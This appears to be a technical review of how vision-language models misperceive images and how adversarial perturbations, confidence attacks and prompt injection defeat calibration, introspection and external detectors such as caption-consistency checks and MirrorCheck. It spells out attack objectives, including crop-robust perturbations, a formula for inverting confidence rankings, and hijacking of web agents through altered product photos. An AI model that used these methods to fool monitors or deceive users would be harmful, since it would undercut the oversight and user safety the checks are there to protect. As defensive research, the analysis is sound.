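A model can describe visual details of an image it was never given. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching any images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in benchmark tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers call these descriptions mirages and found no noticeable difference between them and descriptions of real images.

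A model can produce a mirage and still answer correctly. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without the images. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Such models exploit patterns in the questions and answer options. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell in most categories when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess, so it had apparently used some of those patterns only while behaving as if it had an image.

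A detailed description in a chain of thought is therefore poor evidence that the model consulted the picture. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing the model's answers with and without the image, since an answer that stays the same probably didn't depend on it. This check would not expose a photograph of poison disguised so that the model sees juice. The disguised image changes the answer, so the model would pass the check.

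Training models to decline when they lack evidence has a similar gap. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a method that eliminated mirages for blank images. The remaining failures came from genuine images of the right kind that didn't match the question. A successful disguise gives the model the same kind of plausible but wrong image. The model also declined to answer questions about some valid images.

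### A second look at a false representation

VisualSwap tests whether a model notices that accurate visual tokens contradict its earlier text. When an attacker has altered the image x to x′, there is no such contradiction:

| | Source of the earlier text | Visual tokens during the second look |
|---|---|---|
| VisualSwap | f(A) | f(B), accurate |
| Altered image | f(x′) | f(x′), still false |

A model that paid full attention to its visual tokens would do well in the first case. In the second, it would find the same juice it had already described and might become more confident in its mistake. Shi and colleagues suggest rewarding models for visual attention during training, which could correct careless reading but not false information in the tokens themselves.

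Asking several questions in separate conversations also makes the model look again, with no earlier text to mislead it. Whether this helps depends on what the attacker targeted. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar compared their attack on Qwen3-VL's visual tokens with one that only trained the image to produce a chosen answer to one question. The second attack worked well on that question but often failed when the researchers reworded it or asked about the original object. Even at 16/255, it achieved a consistent replacement in about 24% of cases, a third of the rate for the visual-token attack, which gave the model the same false representation for every question.

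The swap results are more encouraging for a model that asks the parent for another photograph, because the new picture would arrive in a new user turn, where the models in VisualSwap recovered most of their accuracy. If the attacker had altered only the first file, the new photograph would give the model accurate tokens. It would also avoid setting off a backdoored encoder if the trigger was in the first file, but not if the trigger was a sticker on the bottle.

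### Cropping under noise and attack

In *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested second looks on damaged and attacked images. In the visual chain of thought they studied, the model predicts a box around the relevant part of the image, crops it, and answers from both the crop and the whole image. They compared two small open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and VisCoT-7B, with and without this step. The tests covered four question sets and 12 kinds of perturbation, including blur, noise and four white-box attacks on the encoder.

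Their measure of fragility is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses:

relative drop = (clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy) / clean accuracy

The average drop was 26.3% with cropping and 18.6% without. But cropping started from a higher accuracy and still gave better answers in 79 of the 96 comparisons. On scanned receipts, for example, a PGD attack reduced LLaVA's accuracy from 33% to 9% with cropping, a larger relative drop than the fall from 9% to 3% without it.

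The averages for the four attacks alone, calculated from the accuracies that Xu and colleagues report, show how much of the benefit remained:

| Method | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image only | 33.9% | 26.2% |
| Whole image and crop | 49.6% | 31.3% |

Cropping improved accuracy by about 16 points on clean images but by only 5 on attacked ones. The attacks were untargeted, so the results don't show whether a crop would reveal a disguised object.

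Xu and colleagues attribute the fragility to which region the model selects. The further a perturbation moved the predicted box from the correct location, the more accuracy fell. *Global Context or Local Detail?* (2026) describes a related weakness, in which models rely too heavily on a highlighted or enlarged region when it is the wrong one.

In a further test, Xu and colleagues perturbed both the whole image and the crops. They report that this lowered accuracy further, and it did in every comparison using ordinary noise and blur. Under the white-box attacks, however, accuracy rose in 14 of 32 comparisons, once from 20.0% to 35.3%. Those results are too erratic to show what an attacker would gain by targeting the crops.

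The proposed repair adds Grounding DINO, a separate model that finds image regions matching a piece of text. It selects every region that scores above a confidence threshold, and the vision-language model receives these as extra crops. Accuracy rose by about 6% on average, with gains often above 10% on questions about documents. The attacks had targeted the vision-language model's encoder, so they may have left Grounding DINO largely unaffected. An attacker who knew about the repair could target both. The extra crops also go through the original encoder, so selecting better regions can't help if that encoder encodes their contents incorrectly.

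### Whether a perturbation survives a crop

Cropping and enlarging an image changes how the encoder divides it into patches. At eight times magnification, a change to one pixel spreads over roughly an 8 × 8 block, so a perturbation computed for the whole image may lose its effect. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar didn't require their perturbations to survive rescaling or compression, and tested them only at the resolution used to compute them. Their success rates therefore don't apply to a model that zooms in.

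*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) notes that random resizing and padding can disrupt a perturbation while preserving most of what the image shows. One defence it tests makes three different crops of each image.

An attacker who expects crops can prepare for them by computing one perturbation that works across many:

maximise the average over crops c of sim(f(c(x′)), f(t))

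Here c crops and enlarges a random part of the image, and t is the target. This is harder because one set of small changes must work at many positions and scales. But an attack that fails against a transformation it was not designed for may succeed once the attacker plans for it. For example, *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) tested JPEG compression against attacks on agents that operate a computer. At 75% quality, the original attack succeeded 22.6% of the time, and one that allowed for compression succeeded 41.3% of the time.

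Tests of methods for looking again often use accidental damage rather than deliberate attacks. *RECAP* (2026), for example, tests its method on images with random noise, compression, missing patches and pasted icons. None of these pushes the encoder towards a chosen false answer, so good results on them are weak evidence that the method would withstand an attacker who anticipates the crop.

A second look at a video can bring in new evidence if the model samples different frames. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar altered only the frames that Qwen3-VL would sample from each clip, and they note that a different sampling rate would select unaltered frames. A model that checked a suspicious clip by sampling other frames could escape that attack, though an attacker could alter every frame in response.

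### When tools improve safety without improving perception

Even if a model becomes safer when it uses an image tool, the tool may not have helped it perceive anything. In *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models solve a harmless visual puzzle before sending them one of 202 jailbreak attempts. The jailbreaks used printed text or generated pictures, not adversarial perturbations. When Qwen3-VL-235B used an image tool on the puzzle, the jailbreak success rate fell from 36.1% to 23.8%. All seven models compared became harder to jailbreak.

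The tool never processed the jailbreak image. When its output was replaced with a blank or noisy picture, the attack success rate was still only 25.7%, while an earlier text-only exchange had little effect. Tian and colleagues conclude that calling the tool shifts the model's internal state towards refusing.

Tools can also improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to the crops. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) cites several studies in which most of the gain from training models to use visual tools came from the models' own abilities, not from the images the tools returned. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that a model can zoom in on an irrelevant region and still answer correctly. To show that a second look corrected a misperception, an experiment would have to compare the model's answers with the real crop and with an uninformative one, using the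 same attacked image. A general shift towards refusing would not protect the parent with the disguised bottle, because asking whether a child can drink juice seems harmless.

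## Can the model tell that its perception is unreliable?

A model that mistakes disguised poison for juice could still protect a child if it detected that its perception was unreliable, because it could request another photograph. This requires a confidence measure that falls when perception fails. Existing measures often barely react to noisy or dark images, and an attacker can supply false evidence that looks clear.

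### Three measures of confidence

Verbalized confidence is the model's own statement of how sure it is, such as "95%". Token probability comes from the numbers the model uses to choose its words. One common version averages the probabilities of the T tokens in an answer:

confidence = [p(y₁) + p(y₂) + … + p(y_T)] / T

The third measure, agreement across samples, is the share of repeated answers that match the first one.

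The three measures can disagree about a single answer. Suppose a model answers that a bottle contains "fruit juice", with a probability of 0.9 for "fruit" and 0.8 for "juice". The mean token probability is 0.85. If seven of ten further answers also mention juice, the agreement is 0.7. The model's stated confidence may still be 95%.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort n answers into groups B₁, B₂ and so on by confidence, then average the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each group by its size:

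ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0, but its confidence may still not separate right answers from wrong ones. AUC measures this separation. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The table applies both measures to invented sets of ten answers.

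| Model and photographs | Confidence | Right answers | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, ordinary photographs | 90% on all ten | 9 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Model B, ordinary photographs | 100% on eight, 50% on two | All eight, and one of the two | 0 | 0.94 |
| Model A, some photographs disguised | 90% on all ten | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated on ordinary photographs, but only model B's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check.

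Ding, Ni and Bi (2025), in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, compared stated confidence, token probability and agreement on three open models. They converted each measure into "confident" or "not confident" and counted how often confident answers were right and unconfident ones wrong. On questions about basic visual understanding, LLaVA-1.5's stated confidence matched the correctness of its answers 41% of the time, against 71% for both token probability and agreement. For Qwen2.5-VL, all three measures scored between 57% and 60%. The comparison favours token probability and agreement, because the researchers chose cut-offs for them using separate questions with known answers but made no such adjustment for stated confidence.

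Asking for confidence after the answer made confident errors more common. On one set of knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-VL was wrong but confident in 13.5% of cases when it gave its answer and confidence together, and in 67.1% when it judged its answer in a second turn. Ding and colleagues suggest that the model treats its earlier answer as evidence that it knows the subject.

Agreement among samples has a further weakness when an attacker has altered the image, because all ten samples use the same visual tokens. If those tokens clearly represent juice, the model may answer "juice" ten times.

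### Noisy, blurred and dark photographs

Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do not Know*, tested whether models state lower confidence as images get worse. They put 78 questions about photographs to GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old models. Each photograph came in its original form and with five levels of random noise, blur or JPEG compression. The researchers checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

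Accuracy fell as the damage increased, but confidence mostly stayed between 80% and 100%. In one example, GPT-4V correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After the researchers added a little noise, it said there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence. The models did worse still on counting questions, where they had to give a range they were 95% sure contained the right number. The range usually contained it less than 25% of the time.

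The models sometimes refused to answer, and they recognised heavy blur more readily than noise. They occasionally misidentified a noisy photograph as a pointillist painting, which is made up of small dots. Gemini blocked eight harmless images under its safety settings, probably because it misclassified the distortion as explicit content. GPT-4V refused most often on the hard questions and was the best calibrated on them. Part of that advantage comes from the scoring, which excludes refused questions and so removes some of the hardest cases.

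Borszukovszki and colleagues could not compare stated confidence with token probability because GPT-4V and the other two models are closed. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) makes this comparison on two open models with about two billion parameters each. The models identified the food in each of 100 photographs from four options, first in the original and then under 18 combinations of damage type and severity.

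Qwen2-VL's stated confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in every condition. Its token probability separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with an AUC usually above 0.9. SmolVLM gave a usable confidence figure in only one of five trial attempts. Its token probabilities also gave some indication of whether its answers were right, but less consistently.

Some of the most striking figures have very little behind them. On clean photographs, Qwen2-VL was right 99% of the time, so its AUC of 0.92 depends on where a single mistake ranked among 99 right answers. Conditions with more mistakes give better evidence:

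| Damage | Mistakes in about 100 answers | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Severe motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The last row shows that token probability fails in severe low light. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but its average token probability dropped by less than six percentage points and its stated confidence by about three. Ferdous also tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales all confidence values but can't reveal which answers are wrong when those values are nearly constant. It improved calibration under mild damage but raised the ECE in severe low light from 0.65 to 0.76.

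Even a good internal signal that perception is unreliable may not help the model deliberate. Developers can calculate token probabilities from the model's output, but the chain of thought contains only words. A specification that mentions doubt can affect the reasoning only if the model expresses its doubt there or developers feed the probabilities back to it.

### Separating doubt about seeing from doubt about reasoning

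A single confidence score doesn't show what the model is unsure about. A score of 50% could mean the model can't tell which medicine is in a photograph, or that it recognises the medicine but doesn't know whether it is safe in pregnancy. A sharper photograph would help with the first problem, while asking a pharmacist would help with the second.

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to give separate scores. The model describes the image, reasons from the description and answers, then rates its confidence in both the description and the reasoning from 0 to 10. The researchers convert the ratings to the scale from 0 to 1 and combine them with a harmonic mean:

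c = 2 × c_see × c_reason / (c_see + c_reason)

If the model rates its confidence in its perception at 0.2 and in its reasoning at 0.9, the combined score is about 0.33, which gives the lower score more weight than an ordinary average of 0.55 would. The combined score is still too high if the answer needs both steps to be right, because the probability that both are right can't exceed 0.2.

The researchers trained the models with reinforcement learning on 12,000 visual reasoning problems. Leaving out the weights on the three terms, the reward was:

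reward = a − (c − a)² − (c_see − s)²

Here a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the second term penalises misplaced confidence. The third term needs a target s for the visual score, but the training data did not include the facts needed to check each description, so the researchers estimated s from two signals. They hid 80% of the image and measured how much the model's word probabilities changed, which indicates whether the description depends on the image. They also measured how uncertain the model was about each word. The target is high when hiding the image has a large effect and the model is sure of its words.

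The method improved both calibration and accuracy on 13 benchmarks. The table gives the averages, with the best competing method for comparison.

| Qwen3-VL model | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 51.6% | 0.421 | 0.524 |
| 4B, best competing method | 70.4% | 0.167 | 0.694 |
| 4B, VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.098 | 0.763 |
| 8B, original | 61.0% | 0.401 | 0.553 |
| 8B, best competing method | 73.1% | 0.171 | 0.670 |
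| 8B, VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.071 | 0.764 |

Some of the improvement in ECE comes from better answers. The original 4B model was severely overconfident, so raising its accuracy by 21 points could have reduced the ECE by up to 0.21 without any change in confidence. The rise in AUC shows that the model's confidence also became more informative. Asking for two scores barely changed the ECE until the researchers also trained the visual score against s.

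In another test, the researchers removed the images from a set of maths problems. The original 4B model's average confidence fell from 93% to 70%, while the trained model's fell from 83% to 22%. The trained model could therefore detect that it lacked visual evidence.

A good disguise would probably still get a high visual score, because the description would depend on the altered image and the model would assign a high probability to the word "juice".

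### Does confidence depend on the reasoning?

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence responds to what the model has written. They replaced the image description, the reasoning or the answer with an alternative and asked for a new confidence score. For the original 4B model, changing the description had almost no effect on the distribution of confidence scores in about 40% of comparisons. After VL-Calibration training, that share rose to between 82% and 90%, depending on the benchmark.

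These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the training. The trained model gives two scores, and the researchers averaged the changes in both, although a new description might reasonably affect only the visual one. The increase was also much smaller for the 8B model, from 64–73% to 70–79%. And two descriptions may deserve the same confidence if both are accurate.

A second test avoids the last problem by comparing correct text with the same text containing one planted mistake. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mistake lowered the trained models' confidence by an average of only 0.053 at 4B and 0.065 at 8B. The original models' confidence fell slightly more, by 0.059 and 0.084. Mistakes in the image description had the least effect, even though the models could still check the description against the true image.

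Yang and colleagues also hid some or all of the models' written reasoning when asking for a confidence score. Confidence fell a little as they hid more of the text, but rose again when they hid all of it. In the trained models, average confidence was slightly higher with no reasoning visible than with all of it visible.

Doubts expressed in the reasoning had little effect on confidence either. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" appeared in 22.5% of the original model's chains of thought and 57.2% of the trained model's. Confidence measured just before and just after such a phrase differed by at most 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the trained one. Neither model's confidence tended to fall. In one example, the original model corrected itself repeatedly, reached a wrong answer and rated its confidence 9 out of 10.

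These results are consistent with the missing-image test. The researchers changed or hid the reasoning but left the image and question available, so a model could estimate its chance of success from those alone. Its confidence score can therefore match its average success rate even if it never checks the particular description behind an answer. Longer reasoning would have little effect on such a score, even if it revealed a reason for doubt.

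### Missing evidence and false evidence

Blur, noise and darkness remove evidence. If a photograph is so dark that poison and juice would look the same, a model should rely on the information it had before the photograph, and its confidence should drop. Staying confident in such cases is a mistake that better training could correct.

A targeted attack replaces the missing evidence with evidence for something false. Suppose a model is 98% confident that each of 1,000 ordinary photographs shows juice, and it is right about 980 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. An attacker then adds 1,000 photographs of poison that produce the same representations. The model is still 98% confident that each photograph shows juice, but it is now right only 49% of the time. It cannot detect the change from the representations because they are the same for juice and poison. Assuming in advance that some images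 have been tampered with could lower its confidence, but would lower it for photographs of real juice as well.

Some real attacks only make a model uncertain, while others, like the visual-token attack on Qwen3-VL, can make it perceive an object the attacker chose. Confidence measures might catch the first kind of failure, but good results on noisy photographs are weak evidence that they would catch the second.

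### Attacks on confidence itself

An attacker can also change a model's confidence without changing its answer. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, showed this on image classifiers. If κ(x) is the classifier's confidence in its answer for image x, their attack computes:

x′ = x − ε × sign(∇κ(x)) if the answer is right

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇κ(x)) if the answer is wrong

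The gradient ∇κ(x) gives the direction in which changing each pixel would raise confidence. The attack uses this to lower confidence in right answers and raise it in wrong ones. If a change would alter the answer, the program halves ε and tries again.

The attack had full access to the EfficientNet classifier and a perturbation budget of about 1.3/255. It left accuracy at 77.7%, but almost all of the classifier's most confident 20% of answers were now wrong. Averaged over every possible confidence threshold, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 6.9% to 55.3%. The worst possible value for a classifier with this accuracy is about 55.8%, so the attack had come close to giving every wrong answer more confidence than every correct one.

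Averaging the confidence of several networks helped but did not stop the attack. The attack also worked on SelectiveNet, which learns to reject doubtful images. In one version, the error rate on accepted images rose from 0.67% to 8.29%. The attacker has to know which answers are right, or have a good way of guessing.

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to four open vision-language models. They allowed perturbations of up to 8/255 and rejected any altered image that changed even one character of the model's answer. They attacked seven measures of confidence, including token probability and small classifiers that predict mistakes from the model's internal vectors.

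On clean images, the typical AUC was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and benchmark. Under attack it fell to 0.09 or lower, so the measures usually gave wrong answers more confidence than right ones. This attack required knowing which answers were right. An attacker without that knowledge can lower the model's confidence where it was originally high and raise it where it was originally low. The researchers tested this version on two measures, and the AUC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, which is worse than guessing.

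The damage matters most when a system uses confidence to decide which answers to accept. One such system, set to accept 10% of wrong answers on clean images, accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected when the images were attacked. When the attack targeted the system's own confidence measure, the answers it accepted were less accurate than the full set of answers on every model and benchmark.

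Classifiers trained to be more robust to attack performed worse on clean images. In one test, a classifier had an AUC of 0.87 on clean images and 0.06 under attack. The most robust version reached only 0.39 under attack, and its AUC on clean images fell to 0.63. A separate model that judged the answers was more resistant to attack, but only when the attacker had no access to it.

The attack is harder when it must keep a long answer unchanged, which might favour models that reason in writing. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this with answers typically about 25 to 100 tokens long. The attack still reversed the ranking based on token probability on all four models. The classifiers that read internal vectors failed on two models but stayed above chance on the other two, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.62. The researchers could not explain why those two models resisted.

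The attack needs the model's weights and a new calculation for every image, and its perturbations don't transfer to other models. A closed commercial model is therefore less exposed to it than to the transferable disguises that fooled GPT-5.4 and others. Saving the image as a JPEG at 50% quality also removed between a quarter and two-thirds of the attacker's control over the model's confidence.

These experiments are the closest available measurement of confidence under targeted perturbations, but they don't cover the disguised bottle, because the attacks leave the model's answer unchanged and a disguise changes it. The main results also leave out verbalized confidence, the measure a model can most easily use in its chain of thought. No one has yet measured how sure models say they are when an attacker has made one object look like another.

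### Noticing an altered internal state

A model might notice tampering in its internal state even if its ordinary confidence stays high. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Anthropic's Claude models by adding a concept to their internal activations. The researcher first finds a vector v that represents a concept such as bread, for example by comparing the model's activations on prompts about bread with those on other prompts. He then adds it to the activations h at a chosen layer:

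h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the injection. The model is told in its prompt that a researcher may have injected a thought, and is asked whether it detects one. The models sometimes detected the injection and named the concept. According to a published summary of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the strongest model did both in about 20% of trials.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied how open models detect injected concepts. In its main tests, models detected injections at moderate rates and never reported one when nothing had been injected. Detection relied on two groups of internal features. One group promotes the default answer that there is no injected thought, and the other responds to unusual changes and suppresses the first group. To name the concept, the models mostly used different mechanisms in later layers.

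The ability to detect injections appeared after preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. Before this training, models reported injections about as often when there were none as when there was one. Refusal training seems to hide some of the ability. When the researchers removed the internal direction linked to refusals from Gemma3-27B, detection at one injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The model both detected the injection and named the concept in only 24.1% of trials, so it often detected a change without identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found the same gap between detection and identification in other large open models.

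The results also depended on the prompt. When the researchers gave no background and only asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, detection fell and false alarms increased. A user who sends a photograph would not normally hint that anything was unusual.

Developers can train models directly to detect injected concepts. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) fine-tuned seven models on examples with and without injections. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections of new concepts, compared with 7.9% before training, and raised no false alarms on clean inputs. But detection worked only on vectors similar to those used in training. On Gemma 2 9B, it fell to between 0% and 9% for vectors calculated in ways that gave very different directions.

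Learning to detect injected vectors did not help the models resist them. When the researchers injected vectors that pushed models towards wrong answers to factual questions, all five models gave the intended wrong answer more often after detection training than before. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. One reason is that the original models often produced nonsense under strong injections, while the trained models wrote fluent but wrong answers. The training also damaged other abilities and made Qwen 2.5 32B more likely to comply with harmful requests, even without an injection.

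*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions whether models that succeed at these tests detect changes to their activations. The researchers added a condition in which they told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not alter its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought even then. When "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a separate option, the models could not reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from altered activations. The researchers conclude that the models may detect only that something is unusual.

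For safety, noticing that something is unusual could be enough, but the false perception would have to look unusual to the model.

### How far this applies to false visual tokens

The injection experiments changed the activations of language models during text-only conversations. *Latent Introspection* by Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) comes closer than the others to the situation of a model with false visual tokens. It injected a concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then asked about the injection after it had stopped. The model had to find the change in its stored representation of the earlier text, much as it would have to find a forgery in stored visual tokens.

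After an injection, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave "yes" a probability of only 0.3% when simply asked whether one had occurred. Adding a document that explained how a model might detect an injection raised the probability to 39.9%, compared with 0.8% when there was no injection. The signal was much stronger in the middle and later layers but faded just before the output. The model may therefore contain evidence of tampering that doesn't show up in its default answers. However, the document doesn't help every model. It reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

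An injected concept fits its surroundings less well than a good disguise does. A vector for "death" added to an unrelated conversation gives the model a conflict to notice. A photograph disguised as one of juice produces tokens much like those of real juice, and they fit a question about whether a child can have a drink. To detect the disguise, the model would have to notice whatever small differences remain, and none of the injection studies tested whether it can.

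Identifying an injection, as the experiments define it, also differs from correcting a perception. The model only has to name the concept the researcher added. For the disguised bottle, that concept is juice, which the model already reports. To correct its perception, the model would have to name the poison that the attack hid.

### What a specification could ask of a doubtful model

A specification can still make good use of any doubt a model reports. If the model scores its confidence in seeing and in reasoning separately, low confidence in seeing could lead it to ask for a closer photograph, and low confidence in reasoning could lead it to refer the user to an expert. If it can't get better evidence, it could decline to identify the object and explain which facts it couldn't confirm.

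The rule should also take the possible harm into account. Suppose asking a parent to check the bottle has a cost k, and wrongly approving poison has a cost H. If p is the probability that the model has mistaken poison for juice, asking is worthwhile when:

p × H > k

If the harm is 10,000 times as bad as asking the question, the model should ask whenever p is above 0.01%. Stated confidence is far too coarse for this threshold. On VL-Calibration's scale from 0 to 10, the smallest nonzero doubt a model can express is 10%, which is 1,000 times the threshold.

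Telling a model to be more doubtful doesn't solve the problem. When Ding and colleagues told LLaVA "I don't think your answer is right" before asking for its confidence, it rejected every answer it had given. Attackers could also exploit a rule about doubt by lowering the model's confidence on genuine photographs until it stopped helping.

The specification could require a check for the most dangerous questions even when the model is confident. Whenever someone asks whether a child can drink from a bottle in a photograph, the model could ask them to read out the name on the label. This takes a few seconds and adds evidence that altering the photograph can't affect. A wild mushroom has no label, so the rule would have to forbid the model from calling one safe to eat based on a photograph alone.

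## Which checks outside the reasoning catch a false perception?

When an attacker disguises poison as juice, a check outside the model's reasoning may still catch the false perception. The share of attacks that get past both the model and the check is:

P(both wrong) = P(model wrong) × P(check wrong | model wrong)

A check that works from the same representation z as the model can have a second factor close to 1, even if it is excellent on ordinary photographs. The factor tends to fall as the check shares less with the attacked encoder. A check might run the same encoder on changed copies of the image, use a different encoder, or rely on evidence that no encoder handles, such as a name the user types.

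### Describing the image before judging the request

Some safety methods turn the picture into words first. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, found that open models often complied with harmful requests that came with a picture but refused the same requests in text alone. On one set of harmful questions that didn't depend on their pictures, four of five models gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time with the picture, and nearly always without it. The researchers' method, ECSO, uses this difference:

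1. The model answers the request as usual.
2. It judges whether its own answer is harmful. If not, the user receives that answer.
3. If the answer is harmful, the model describes the image in words, with the user's question in mind.
4. It answers again from the description, without the image.

On eight types of harmful request, ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmless answers from 48.8% to 86.4%. (The paper gives the first average as 32.1%, but its eight category scores average 48.8%, which also matches the 37.6-point gain it reports.)

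ECSO improves a model's judgement but not its perception. If the model mistakes a disguised bottle of poison for fruit juice, its answer, "yes, your child can drink the juice", does not look harmful in step 2, so the method never reaches the description step. Even if it did, the same model would write the description from the same visual tokens and call the poison "a bottle of fruit juice". Dropping the image would then discard any trace of the poison that z still carried.

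### An agent with two descriptions of one picture

A description from a separate model can be more useful, as an early experiment on web agents showed. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on a classified-ads site, a forum and a shop. The agent, built on the now old GPT-4o, received a screenshot of each page and captions from a small open captioning model. The attacker was an ordinary seller who could alter only his own product's photograph, which covered less than 5% of the page. He used projected gradient descent (PGD), with a budget of 16/256, to make the captioner write a sentence of his choice. The sentence appeared in 92% of captions, and the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks.

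The agent also had the screenshot, which could have exposed the false caption. Wu and colleagues first told the agent to trust the picture over the text when the two disagreed, then to stop immediately if it noticed an inconsistency. Neither prompt reduced the attack's success. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the captions lowered the success rate only to 27.5%.

An explicit comparison worked much better. The researchers had GPT-4o caption each image separately and replaced the original caption if the two disagreed. Attacks on the captioner then almost never succeeded. The method required many more calls to the model, since 70% of the pages had more than ten images.

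The researchers also attacked GPT-4o's own captions with perturbations computed on four public CLIP encoders, and 38% of the captions followed the attacker's text. From this they calculated that the attack would succeed against the consistency check at most 38% of the time, but they did not run it on the full system with the check. In a similar agent that used only GPT-4o's captions, the attack achieved its goal in 19% of tasks. A better perturbation would raise the 38% limit, and attacks on commercial models have improved considerably since 2024.

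The same study shows how much a check depends on separate evidence. The researchers added either an evaluator, which reviews the agent's actions and can make it try again, or a value function, which scores possible actions before the agent chooses one. They gave each either an honest caption or the attacker's. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

| Added component | Component gets the honest caption | Component gets the false caption |
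|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 25% | 36% |
| Value function | 26% | 38% |

Without either component, the rate was 31%. The extra review made the agent safer when it used genuine evidence but less safe when it used the forged caption.

Consistency checks have done badly against a newer attack. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) tested one that compares independent captions with the agent's interpretation of the images, along with other defences for agents. The attack still succeeded between 86.5% and 91.9% of the time, at most 5.4 points less than with no defence. It targets the step in which the agent selects a product on the page by its identifier, so comparing captions monitors the wrong step. Compressing or blurring every product image could suppress the attack substantially, but it made the agent considerably worse at its normal tasks.

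A check can also miss an attack because the evidence isn't in the image. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) uses pages on which the visible request looks harmless and the malicious destination appears only in the HTML. A defence that examines only the screenshot can't detect that destination. This is prompt injection rather than misperception, but a disguised product photograph on a shopping page could exploit the same gap.

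### Detectors that look for signs of an attack

Other checks try to detect that somebody has altered the image. Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, do this by turning the model's caption back into a picture:

caption = F(x′)

x_gen = G(caption)

raise an alarm if sim(e(x′), e(x_gen)) < τ

MirrorCheck feeds the model's description of an image to an image generator, then uses a separate encoder to compare the generated picture with the original. It flags the original as a possible attack if their similarity falls below a threshold. If the model describes a photograph of poison as juice, the generator draws juice, and the encoder should find that the two pictures differ. The check fails if the disguise also fools the encoder, because its encoding of the photograph then resembles that of juice. This is a real risk because MirrorCheck relies mainly on CLIP encoders, and the ETH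 Zurich researchers computed their disguises on CLIP encoders. Fares and colleagues try to reduce the risk by picking encoders at random from a pool and adding a little noise to their weights each time.

*DE-FIVE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) combines two scores. The first uses the Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of waves and shows the balance between coarse and fine detail, which perturbations can disturb. For the second, the method hides 99% of the image at random, repeats this 50 times, and measures how the encoder's average output differs from its output for the whole image. It then compares that difference with the average for 32 known malicious images.

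*SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on harmless pairs of images and questions, and on versions of those pairs altered to imitate attacks. The detector uses CLIP features to score whether the image and text fit together, whether they resemble known harmful concepts, and whether the format looks manipulative.

| Detector | Attacks in the main tests | Score | Test against an adaptive attacker |
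|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | Images altered to change the caption or answer | 67% to 99% accuracy | Ten pairs of images and targets |
| DE-FIVE | Prompt injections and jailbreaks | AUC of about 0.95 | None reported |
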